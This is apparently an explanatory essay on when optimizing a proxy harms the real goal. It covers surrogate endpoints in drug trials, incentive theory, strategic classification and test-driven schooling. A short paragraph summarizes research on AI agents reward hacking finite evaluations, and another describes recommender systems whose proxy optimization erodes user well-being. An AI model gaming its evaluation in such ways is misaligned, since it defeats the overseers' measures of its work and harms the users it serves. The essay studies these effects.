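European regulators have approved obicetrapib based on its effect on LDL cholesterol. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) recommended authorization on 23 July, and the European Commission granted it in September. After approval, the drug's maker, NewAmsterdam Pharma, must supply the final results of its outcome trial, PREVAIL, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). NewAmsterdam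 Pharma (2026) planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expected the result in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial doesn't stop then, the company expects it to finish by the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*. The company has also pooled two earlier trials and found 23% fewer major cardiovascular events on obicetrapib. Those trials were designed to measure cholesterol, so this is weaker evidence than PREVAIL will provide.

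Approving a drug for lowering LDL cholesterol is much safer than approving one for raising HDL cholesterol would have been. The cardiovascular researcher Kausik Ray points out in an interview that lowering LDL by five different pathways has prevented cardiovascular events, and he puts the benefit at about 22% for each 38 mg/dl reduction (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). Drugs that work in five different ways are unlikely to share some other effect that prevents these events, so the benefit almost certainly comes from lowering LDL. Inclisiran, another LDL-lowering drug, has since reduced major cardiovascular events in a large trial (2 Minute Medicine, 2026, *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results*). This evidence still cannot rule out a harmful side effect in a new molecule, such as the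 one torcetrapib had even though it lowered LDL cholesterol.

Lowering a marker can fail to reduce a disease even when the marker is one of its causes. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle related to LDL, and genetic studies have long suggested that it causes cardiovascular disease. The drug pelacarsen lowered it by 78% in a trial of 8,323 patients, but the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports no change in the time to a major cardiovascular event.

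Ray still thinks that Lp(a) causes disease. He suggests that lowering it may help people who don't yet have cardiovascular disease, or whose other risks are uncontrolled. The trial enrolled patients with established disease who were already receiving other treatment. He also suggests that treatment may have to last longer, or that only patients with even higher levels may benefit. The first suggestion is close to VanderWeele's mismatch, since the drug would have lowered Lp(a) in patients for whom it no longer matters much. However, Ray offered these explanations after the result was known, and only further trials can test them. In this trial, lowering Lp(a) neither helped patients nor caused measurable cardiovascular harm.

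### The arrhythmia trial

The best-known case of harm dates from the 1980s. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die. Doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* cites this as a notable example of the surrogate paradox because the drugs reduced the extra beats but increased cardiac deaths.

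The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was unusually well suited to testing the marker. The investigators first gave every patient a drug openly and monitored their heart rhythm. They then randomly assigned only the patients whose extra beats the drug had suppressed to continue it or take a placebo. A poor result therefore could not be explained by the drug failing to suppress the extra beats.

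Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported on 1,498 patients after an average of ten months in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Of the 755 who took encainide or flecainide, 63 died (8.3%). Of the 743 who took a placebo, 26 died (3.5%). The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths for every thousand patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia (43 on the drugs against 16 on placebo), and doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent such deaths.

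Both drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. This suppresses stray beats, but in muscle scarred by a heart attack it can also allow a signal to circle back and start a fatal rhythm. The trial could not show whether suppressing stray beats did any good by itself, but any benefit was far too small to offset the drugs' direct harm. A third drug, moricizine, continued into a second trial, where 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo.

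Goldstein and colleagues (1995) nevertheless found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress later had fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. This again shows the difference between selection and intervention, since a doctor could have used a brief test of the drug to identify patients at lower risk, but keeping their extra beats suppressed with these drugs was dangerous.

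### Cancer drugs that delayed progression

Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, because it produces results sooner than overall survival. It is closer to the goal than a blood test because it counts deaths. But the early difference between two treatments usually comes from tumour growth, so a drug can improve this measure while doing damage that shows up later.

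This seems to have happened with PI3K inhibitors, a class of drugs for slow-growing blood cancers. They block an enzyme that cancer cells use to grow and survive. Immune cells also use it, and the drugs can cause serious infections and severe inflammation of the bowel, lungs and liver.

Duvelisib delayed the progression of cancer but was not shown to extend survival. In a trial of 319 patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia or a closely related lymphoma, it delayed progression to a median of 13.3 months, compared with 9.9 months for the antibody ofatumumab. After about five years, median overall survival was 52.3 months on duvelisib and 63.3 months on ofatumumab. The hazard ratio for death was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.51, which is compatible with anything from a useful benefit to a serious harm. Many patients who started on ofatumumab later took duvelisib, which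 makes the survival comparison even harder to interpret. In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of a possible increased risk of death with duvelisib.

The trial compared duvelisib with ofatumumab, which is itself a treatment, so even if duvelisib did shorten lives relative to ofatumumab, it may still have been better than no treatment. The evidence of active harm is clearer for idelalisib, another PI3K inhibitor. Its maker, Gilead, tested adding either idelalisib or a placebo to standard treatment, and stopped six trials of idelalisib combinations in 2016. In the placebo-controlled trials that prompted the decision, about twice as many patients had died on idelalisib as on placebo, many of them from infections.

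In June 2022 the FDA withdrew its approval of a third PI3K inhibitor, umbralisib, after a trial suggested that it too might increase deaths. The agency had approved the drug the year before because it shrank tumours. In April 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers had voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future drugs of this class should need randomized evidence. In 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on assessing overall survival in cancer trials.

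### How often does each result occur?

These drugs are well known partly because they failed, so they cannot show how often a better marker leads to better health. Reviews that follow every drug approved in a given period are more useful. Most of these reviews cover cancer drugs, which regulators often approve based on surrogate markers.

Kim and Prasad (2015), in *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival*, examined the FDA's cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012. Of 54 approvals, 36 were based on a surrogate end point. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 of those 36 drugs had been shown to lengthen life, 18 had failed to show a survival benefit, and 13 still had unknown effects on survival. The 5 drugs with a proven benefit were 22% of the 23 with known results. The share of all 36 with a benefit would be 50% if all 13 unknown drugs proved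 to lengthen life, and 14% if none did.

European approvals show a similar pattern. Davis, Naci and colleagues (2017) followed the cancer drugs that the European Medicines Agency approved between 2009 and 2013. At approval, 44 uses of these drugs had no evidence of longer survival. Later evidence showed longer survival for 3 of the 44 and better quality of life for 5. Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on the condition that the makers run confirmatory trials. More than five years after approval, 20 of 46 uses (43%) had shown a clinical benefit in those trials. This share is higher than in the other reviews, but Liu and colleagues counted more kinds of benefit and included only approvals that required confirmatory trials.

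| Review | Approved uses followed | Later benefit | No benefit shown, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Prasad | 36 | 5 (longer survival) | 31 |
| Davis and colleagues | 44 | 3 (longer survival), 5 (better quality of life) | The rest |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 | 20 (clinical benefit) | 26 |

The last column combines different cases. Some of these drugs probably lengthen life a little, but the trials were too small or too short to detect it, or patients in the comparison group switched to the new drug when their cancer progressed. Others do not lengthen life. The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed progression, and revoked the approval in 2011 after further trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival. A few drugs do harm. The FDA approved gemtuzumab ozogamicin, a leukaemia drug, in 2000 because it induced remissions. Ten years later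 its maker withdrew it in the United States, after a trial in which 5.7% of patients who received it with chemotherapy died during initial treatment, compared with 1.4% on chemotherapy alone. The FDA approved it again in 2017 at a lower dose, so here too the harm depended on how doctors used the drug.

None of the three reviews gives a rate of harm, and missing trials make one hard to estimate. Of the 36 approvals that Kim and Prasad followed, 21 were regular approvals, which usually don't require the maker to test survival afterwards. A company that suspects its drug has no benefit has little reason to pay for a large trial that could confirm it, so the missing results are probably worse than the published ones. A small increase in deaths could also go unnoticed for years among patients who are already seriously ill.

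Reviews of approved drugs also leave out drugs that failed in trials before approval, however long the follow-up. Torcetrapib, for example, raised HDL cholesterol as intended but harmed patients, and Pfizer abandoned it in 2006 before any regulator had approved it.

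## When does work on the proxy take away from the goal?

Taking a pill uses almost no time, so displaced effort hardly mattered in the drug trials. For a teacher or an employee, it can be the largest effect of pursuing a proxy. The standard economic account of when work on a proxy replaces useful work, and when it replaces only idle time, dates from 1991.

### Substitutes and complements

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when a worker (the agent) has several tasks and the employer (the principal) can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a school can test basic skills such as arithmetic but cannot easily test curiosity or creative thinking. If the school pays teachers by test scores, they may drop discussions that develop creative thinking so they can teach more arithmetic.

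In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost, C, such as tiredness and lost free time. The important quantity is C₁₂, the amount by which more effort on one task changes the cost of a further hour on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, as when a teacher who has spent the morning on arithmetic has less energy for discussion. If it is negative, they are complements, as when a teacher who has just marked her pupils' arithmetic may find it easier to choose a harder problem for them to discuss.

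Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without being rewarded for it. Single-task models usually omit this assumption because it doesn't change the best contract. With two tasks it matters a great deal, because a reward for one task can displace useful work on the other only if people would have done that work without a reward.

Suppose a teacher spends four hours a week on basic skills and four on thinking skills when her pay is fixed. Her cost is

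C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂ − a(t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ is her hours on basic skills, t₂ is her hours on thinking skills, k is the cross term C₁₂, and a is her enjoyment of teaching, chosen so that she works four hours on each without a bonus. The school then introduces a bonus worth 3 for each hour of basic skills. She adjusts her hours until t₁ + k·t₂ = a + 3 and t₂ + k·t₁ = a.

| Pay and cross term | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking skills |
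|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 4 | 4 |
| Bonus, substitutes (k = ½) | 8 | 2 |
| Bonus, independent tasks (k = 0) | 7 | 4 |
| Bonus, complements (k = −½) | 8 | 6 |

If the goal is thinking skills alone, the same bonus does active harm when the tasks are substitutes, has no effect on the goal when they are independent, and helps when they are complements. Test scores rise in all three cases. Even with substitutes, only two of the four extra hours spent on basic skills were taken from thinking skills, and the other two came from the teacher's free time.

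Basic skills usually have some value too, which can make up for the loss. With substitutes, the teacher adds four hours of basic skills and drops two hours of thinking skills, so the bonus does harm only if an hour of basic skills is worth less than half an hour of thinking skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for the measured task. When measurement is exact, it is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

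where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the cost of the unmeasured task rises. If basic skills are worth nothing, the school in the example should penalize time spent on them when the tasks are substitutes. When they are complements, it should reward that time even though the skills themselves are worthless.

The effect is most extreme when the agent cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then draws all her attention to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Owners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which they cannot measure. If a job done without any such care is worthless to the owner, the best contract pays a fixed fee. Holmström (2016) explains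 in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that a principal can encourage an unmeasured task by paying less for the measured one that competes with it.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that an agent has a fixed budget of effort and that its evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, and prove that the resulting division of effort is worse than the best possible one. The shortfall is a lost opportunity, but not necessarily active harm. Suppose that quality has two aspects, each worth the square root of the effort put into it, and the agent has 10 units of effort. An even split gives a total value of 4.47. An agent guided half by the true goal and half by an evaluation that covers only one aspect puts 8 units into that aspect and 2 into the other, which gives 4.24. That is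 5% less than the best split but far better than no effort. The evaluation would do active harm only if the agent had been dividing its effort more evenly before it began.

### What an action does at the margin

Even within a single task, an agent can also choose actions that raise the measure a lot but advance the goal very little. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk is the noise in the measure. Distortion is low when the actions that raise the measure most also advance the goal most. The correlation that matters is therefore between each action's marginal effect on the measure and its marginal effect on the goal.

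Marks and learning may be closely correlated because some pupils have more help at home. But a teacher cannot change who has help at home, so she can't use this correlation to predict what another hour of drill would do.

Suppose an hour of explaining adds 1 point to a pupil's marks and 2 to her learning, while an hour of drill adds 3 to her marks and nothing to her learning. Suppose also that the two activities do not interact and become more tiring at the same rate. A teacher who works only for marks will do three hours of drill for every hour of explaining. To find out whether rewarding marks improves learning, multiply each activity's effect on marks by its effect on learning and add the results:

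(1 × 2) + (3 × 0) = 2

The total is positive, so the reward improves learning. However, one hour of explaining and three of drill tire the teacher as much as about 3.2 hours of explaining, which would have added 6.3 points to learning instead of 2. The school gets only 32% of the learning that the same effort could have produced. If each hour of drill also taught a bad habit that lowered learning by 1 point, the total would be 2 − 3 = −1, and the reward would do active harm even though the teacher behaved the same way.

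Holmström gives a simpler case, where an agent can raise the measure either by doing the main task or by manipulating the figures. The principal then pays for some worthless performance, which he describes as waste. His real-world example is the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in only about $2.6 million and cost each customer very little, but they were illegal. The bank paid $185 million in penalties and, in Holmström's view, suffered much greater damage to its reputation. The manipulation did harm mainly through these side effects, though it may also have displaced useful work.

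### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) distinguish gaming, which changes the algorithm's prediction but not the target it is meant to predict, from improvement, which changes both. They imagine a software company that prefers job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Extra contributions are improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if better engineers simply tend to contribute more.

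Miller and colleagues classify a rule by how much people's responses to it change the target on average. If the change is positive, they say the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, they say it encourages gaming, so their formal definition of gaming includes both responses that leave the target unchanged and responses that make it worse.

A rule that rewards a feature with no effect on the target can still encourage improvement. Suppose study builds skill, skill leads to contributions, and the company hires on contributions alone. Applicants can study more, pad their contributions directly, or do both. In the model by Miller and colleagues, the average change in skill is −C₁₂, where C₁₂ is again the cross term in the cost of the two activities. If C₁₂ is −0.5, study makes contributing easier, so applicants study more and skill rises by 0.5. If it is zero, they only pad their contributions.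 If it is 0.5, padding replaces study and skill falls by 0.5. The hiring rule and the causal diagram are the same in all three cases.

A proxy that does not cause the goal leads to causal Goodhart only if people raise it without advancing the goal, and whether they do so depends on the resources each way of raising it requires. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving uses people's resources more efficiently than every way of gaming. The paper also shows that a decision-maker who deals with people repeatedly can encourage improvement in the long run through classifier design alone.

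*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies responses that raise a person's score and may also make a good outcome more likely, as when a borrower pays down debts. Suppose a bank would lend to anyone scoring at least 60 if nobody responded to the rule, and applicants find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 10 points. If the increase doesn't change their chance of repaying, the bank should require 70, so that the same people pass as before. If it makes them more likely to repay, the best threshold is somewhere from 60 to 70.

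However, Shrivastava and colleagues assume that a borrower who raises their score to 70 is as likely to repay as one who had that score all along. Under this assumption, responding to the rule can never make anyone a worse borrower. The assumption also rules out causal Goodhart, in which trying to raise the score breaks the relationship between score and outcome.

Even a real improvement can be a lost opportunity if it takes the place of a better one. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models how a change in one feature leads to changes in others. A better diet lowers cholesterol, which lowers the risk of heart disease. A statin also lowers cholesterol, but a doctor may prefer the patient to change her diet, since the drug can have side effects. Both are improvements, and a rule that rewards low cholesterol doesn't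 distinguish between them.

Gaming a proxy can serve the goal. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) considers qualified applicants whose measured features are too low for a firm to accept them. The firm benefits if these applicants manipulate their features to get accepted, so it may want a rule that leads unqualified applicants to improve but still lets qualified ones manipulate.

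### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) asks when optimizing an incomplete proxy makes things arbitrarily bad. It describes the world as a list of attributes that people value. For an online content recommender, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Increasing any attribute advances the goal but also uses more of a limited shared resource, such as users' attention. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

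The designer gives the system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, such as revenue and engagement. The system then gradually changes the world to make the proxy as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

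Optimizing the proxy need not reduce the goal, because the gain in the proxy may be worth more than the loss. The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss must outweigh the gain. For any level of the goal, the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Here, compact means that the set includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. So changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or reduce the goal below the chosen level.

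If this condition holds for every level, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy will push the goal down to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, this guarantee also fails for at least one incomplete proxy. With some technical restrictions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition if the benefit of spending more resources on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

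Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of happiness uses twice as many resources as the one before. The goal is highest at x = y = 3.32, where it equals 6.64. If the world starts at x = y = 3, the goal is 6. Maximizing x then raises x to 4.25 and reduces y to zero, so the goal falls to 4.25.

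If the floor on beauty is lowered to −10, the system gives up ten more units of beauty to raise happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32, and the goal falls to about −5.7. The result gets worse as the floor gets lower, even though the proxy hardly rises.

Competition for resources does not by itself cause this damage. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Once x + y reaches 5, each extra unit of y takes away one unit of x. Since y counts twice as much toward the goal, the goal keeps rising no matter how low x is allowed to fall. Competition does harm when the system keeps trading one attribute for another after the trade has started to lower the goal. With diminishing returns, that point eventually comes, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

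The damage depends on the system being allowed to use up what the proxy omits. If the system in the happiness and beauty example must keep beauty at its starting value of 3, it can raise happiness only to 3.58, using idle resources. The goal then rises from 6 to 6.58 instead of falling to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, holding the omitted attributes constant prevents the damage if the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly. They acknowledge that this is hard when there are many omitted attributes and nobody has listed them.

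In these examples the proxy is part of the goal, so raising it does some good, unlike in causal Goodhart. But as Neth notes, the proof that omitted attributes fall to their floors doesn't depend on the proxy being part of the goal. The proof also applies if people care only about beauty and use happiness as a proxy because the two have tended to go together. More happiness then has no value, and maximizing it from x = y = 3 reduces the goal from 3 to zero.

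### Two objections to the theorem, and a doubt about the model

Neth objects that the theorem proves harm only when the floors are low enough, and they may not be. If the world starts at x = y = 2 and beauty cannot fall below zero, maximizing happiness still raises the goal from 4 to 4.25, though the best possible value is 6.64.

His other objection is that compactness excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. If someone rescales the goal to run from 0 to 1 but keeps the ranking of states the same, the condition fails. The system still ends in the same corner, and people there are still worse off than at the starting point, x = y = 3. So compactness cannot separate harmful proxies from harmless ones.

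Neth proposes two other conditions, which correspond closely to the two baselines. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state keeps some omitted attribute above its floor, so full optimization misses the best state and guarantees a lost opportunity. Full optimization does active harm under Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor now and every possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one.

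Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Anyone who knows that no rise in the proxy could make up for losing an omitted attribute already knows most of what the argument is meant to prove. Still, Actual Balance is a more useful condition to check than compactness, because it concerns the present state of the world and what people would lose from it. Like the original theorem, the argument applies only to the end of the process and does not show how soon the goal begins to fall.

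Real systems may also be unable to trade one attribute for another as freely as the model allows, because they choose actions, and a single action usually affects several things people value. Suppose that recommending a good article adds 2 to revenue and 1 to well-being, while recommending clickbait adds 3 to revenue and takes 2 from well-being. A recommender whose proxy is revenue improves well-being if it can find only good articles, but reduces it once it has learned to find clickbait.

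The same proxy can therefore be safe for a weak optimizer and harmful for a strong one, because the strong one can find actions that separate things that usually go together. A more complete proxy makes such actions harder to find, so whether the theorem describes what happens in practice depends partly on whether proxies improve as quickly as the systems that optimize them.

### When resources are idle

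If the proxy and the omitted attributes draw on separate resources, raising the proxy takes nothing from the goal. When the teacher's two tasks were independent, her extra hours teaching basic skills neither helped nor harmed thinking skills. If raising the proxy makes the omitted attributes easier to improve, it can help the goal, as it did when her tasks were complements.

When attributes share a resource limit, idle resources protect the goal only until they run out. Suppose again that people care only about beauty and the proxy is happiness, with both starting at 1 and the same limit of 20. The two attributes use only 4 units, so 16 are idle. The system can use these to raise happiness from 1 to 4.17, which is 98% of the possible rise, without lowering beauty. This is a lost opportunity, because the same resources could have raised beauty to 4.17. But raising happiness the rest of the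 way, to its maximum of 4.25, requires pushing beauty down to its floor, which lowers the goal from 1 to zero.

Neth suggests stopping the optimization when the goal's value begins to fall. That would work here if someone could measure beauty accurately and stop immediately, but people often use a proxy because they cannot measure the goal.

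## Is teaching to the test a waste of time or a harm to pupils?

Teaching to the test means preparing pupils for a particular exam in ways that add little to their knowledge of the subject, such as drilling the exam's question formats. People often treat it as the standard example of wasted effort. In the invented examples so far, whether drill was a waste or a harm depended on which hours it took and what else it taught. Several studies of real schools have compared pupils whose teachers were under pressure to raise scores with similar pupils whose teachers were not.

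### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

The best evidence that teaching to the test is mostly a waste comes from a randomized trial that Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) describe in *Teacher Incentives*. In 1998 a Dutch charity began a two-year programme that offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools in western Kenya, drawn by lot from 100 that needed help. The prizes, such as a suit or a set of bed linen, were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. Schools won them for high average scores on the district exams or for large improvements. To discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away, the charity gave every absent pupil a score below what guessing would earn, in most subjects 15 out of 100 rather than about 25.

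By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the other schools on the formula that decided the prizes. About two thirds of this gain came from a rise of 7 percentage points in the share of pupils who sat the exams, though just as many pupils dropped out of school as before. The other third came from higher marks, which rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

The charity also gave its own test, which didn't affect the prizes. The prize schools did no better on it than the others (the estimate was −0.02). Most of its questions were fill-in-the-blank, whereas the district exams were almost all multiple choice. Pupils in the prize schools were more likely to get at least one of its few hard multiple-choice questions right, probably because they had learned to guess instead of leaving a question unanswered.

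Teachers in the prize schools were absent as often as teachers elsewhere, about one day in five. According to their pupils, they also set no more homework, although 75% of the teachers interviewed said they had set more. But they held more preparation sessions, which took place in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays.

Compared with doing nothing, the programme looks like wasted effort rather than harm. The extra sessions fell outside lesson time, so they displaced little or no teaching, and the separate test showed no sign of a loss. It was still a lost opportunity if the same money could have bought more learning, and Glewwe and colleagues mention that rewarding teachers for attendance had worked in a programme in India.

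But the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. The 95% confidence interval for the separate test runs from about −0.14 to +0.11 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil to somewhere between the 44th and 54th percentiles. Even the difference between the results on the two kinds of test is not statistically significant. In the second year the separate test covered only English and maths, so it could not show whether pupils learned less science or lost interest in school, or what they would otherwise have done with their evenings.

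In the year after the prizes ended, the prize schools' advantage on the formula fell to 0.03 standard deviations, and their pupils were no more likely than others to sit the exams. Their advantage in marks shrank to about 0.08, an estimate too imprecise to show whether pupils had kept all of their gains or none. Other programmes in the same part of Kenya had produced lasting gains in learning.

A similar trial in India had better results. Glewwe and colleagues report that paying teachers for higher scores also improved pupils' answers to unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and raised marks in subjects that earned no bonus. Teacher absence did not fall in India either. The results may differ because of the teachers' training, the size and design of the bonuses, or the tests, some of which were multiple choice and so may have rewarded the same exam technique.

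### Score inflation

Score inflation occurs when scores rise on a test with consequences attached but rise less, or not at all, on another test of similar content. It can happen because an exam covers only a sample of a subject, and teachers learn which parts tend to come up. Texas, for example, published its exam questions after each sitting and changed the content little between 1994 and 1999, according to *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016). Over about the same period, the share of pupils passing the tenth-grade maths exam rose from 57% to 78%, an improvement supporters called the "Texas miracle".

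Some of the score gains in the Texas "miracle" did not come from learning. One analysis found that the Texas exam became easier between 1995 and 1998. *Accountability Texas-style* (Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond, 2008) found that elementary schools in a large urban district disproportionately kept low achievers out of the state test, and that the gains did not show up on a national test with no consequences for the school. In Kentucky, a programme that rewarded teachers raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but had much smaller effects on another test. Glewwe and colleagues also cite studies which found that Virginia school districts served higher-calorie lunches on exam days, and that 4% to 5% of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat.

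Scores can be inflated without anybody being harmed. Suppose pressure on a school raises marks by 10 points on the official exam and by 2 points on another test. Up to 8 points of the gain are inflation, but the pupils have still learned something. The pressure would actively harm them only if they scored lower on the other test than similar pupils without the pressure, or if they lost something that neither test measures.

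Studies that use a second test have mostly found small gains or no change. No Child Left Behind, a US law passed in 2002, required annual tests in reading and maths and threatened schools that missed their targets. According to a 2025 review of the evidence by Chalkbeat, an education news site, the economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already had such rules with states that had to introduce them. In the second group, the share of pupils with at least basic maths skills rose by several percentage points on a national test that carries no consequences. Reading showed no clear effect. The improvement in maths was therefore real, although part of it may be due to extra money that states spent on schools at the same time. Some schools also cut back on art, music, science and social studies, and reading and maths tests don't measure what pupils lost as a result.

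### Two kinds of pressure in Texas

Pupils' later degrees and earnings are harder to inflate than their test scores. Deming and colleagues linked these outcomes to the school records of 887,713 pupils who entered ninth grade in Texas between 1995 and 1999.

Texas rated high schools mainly by the share of pupils who passed a basic exam in tenth grade. Each school's rating depended on the lowest pass rate of any group of pupils in any subject, which was nearly always maths. To avoid the lowest rating, a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, rising by 5 points a year to 50% in 2000. A higher rating, Recognized, required 70% at first and 80% from 1998. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next without changing. Deming and colleagues predicted each school's pass rates from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores. They then compared pupils who entered a school when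 it was close to a threshold with those who entered the same school when it was safely between the two.

The table shows how each kind of pressure changed pupils' results. Low scorers are pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Avoiding the lowest rating, all pupils | Avoiding the lowest rating, low scorers | Reaching a higher rating, all pupils | Reaching a higher rating, low scorers |
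|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time (points) | +0.8* | +4.7* | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Attended a four-year college (points) | +0.6* | +1.9* | −0.7 | −1.8* |
| Earned a bachelor's degree (points) | +0.4* | +1.3* | −0.3 | −0.7* |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$141 | +$298* | −$232 | −$748* |

Pressure to avoid the lowest rating helped pupils. The average gain in earnings was about 1%, which is not statistically significant. Low scorers gained about 2% and were noticeably more likely to finish college. They also took more maths courses, including some well beyond the level of the exam. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for these courses, the effects on degrees and earnings almost disappeared, so the extra maths probably explains them. In these schools, the pressure raised scores at least partly by getting pupils to learn more, and to that extent it did not produce causal Goodhart.

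Pressure to reach the higher rating had no significant effect on pupils overall, but it harmed low scorers. At 25 they earned $748 a year less, about 5% of what low scorers in Texas typically earned. This is probably because schools moved them into special education, the services for pupils with disabilities. Pupils in special education could still take the exam, but their scores did not count towards the school's rating and they could graduate without passing it. The pressure made low scorers 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade, when the usual rate was about 2%. They also took fewer maths courses, and probably easier ones. The harm disappears after adjusting for special education, but this is only suggestive evidence that special education caused it, because schools did not choose these pupils at random.

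The two kinds of school behaved differently because different methods were easier for each, as the multitask model would predict. A typical school near the lower threshold had 212 pupils in a year group, and about 93 of them had failed eighth-grade maths. It could not put them all in special education, so it had to teach them. A typical school near the higher threshold had 114 pupils in a year group, and about 18 had failed, so moving a few of them out of the count could be enough.

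In the schools that were trying to reach the higher rating, the harm to low scorers appeared only in their later education and earnings. They did about as well on the maths exam as they would have without the pressure. The statewide average would also have hidden the harm. Deming notes in *When Does Accountability Work?*, a summary of the study for general readers, that the gains and losses among low scorers roughly cancel out. Each loss was about two and a half times the size of each gain, but fewer low scorers attended the schools that harmed them.

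The study cannot show whether Texas would have been better off with no ratings at all, because every school in it was subject to the same testing system and it compares only more pressure with less. The records cover only colleges and jobs in Texas, although Deming and colleagues found no sign that pressure led more pupils to leave the state. Earnings at 25 are also a poor guide to a whole career, especially for people who have just finished college. Some results depend on how one estimates the pressure. When Deming and colleagues also used year-to-year changes in a school's intake, the gain in low scorers' pass rate fell from 4.7 points to 1.5. The evidence of harm held up better, with an estimated loss of $707 in earnings and a larger fall in college attendance.

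### When Texas tried to close the loophole

In 1999 Texas began to count the exam scores of pupils in special education. *Included To Be Excluded*, a draft paper by Choi, compares schools that had many such pupils with schools that had few, before and after the change. Schools could no longer protect their ratings by moving a pupil into special education, but they could still exempt pupils already there from the exam. For each additional 10 percentage points in a school's share of pupils in special education, the proportion of these pupils who took the exam fell by about 7 percentage points, and schools exempted the weakest pupils first.

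Average scores among the special education pupils who still took the exam rose by about 0.1 standard deviations for the same difference in their share, because the weakest pupils were missing from the average. When Choi followed individual pupils over time, their scores had not improved.

Leaving pupils out of an average is a form of selection that by itself would not have changed how much anyone learned, but it also affected how schools treated those pupils. Among pupils who entered high school in special education, the same 10-point difference lowered the graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points and employment at ages 25 to 29 by 1.2 points. Choi finds that low-performing pupils became more likely to drop out before tenth grade, the year of the exam. So a rule meant to make schools pay attention to these pupils seems to have left some of them worse off.

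### Other long-run studies

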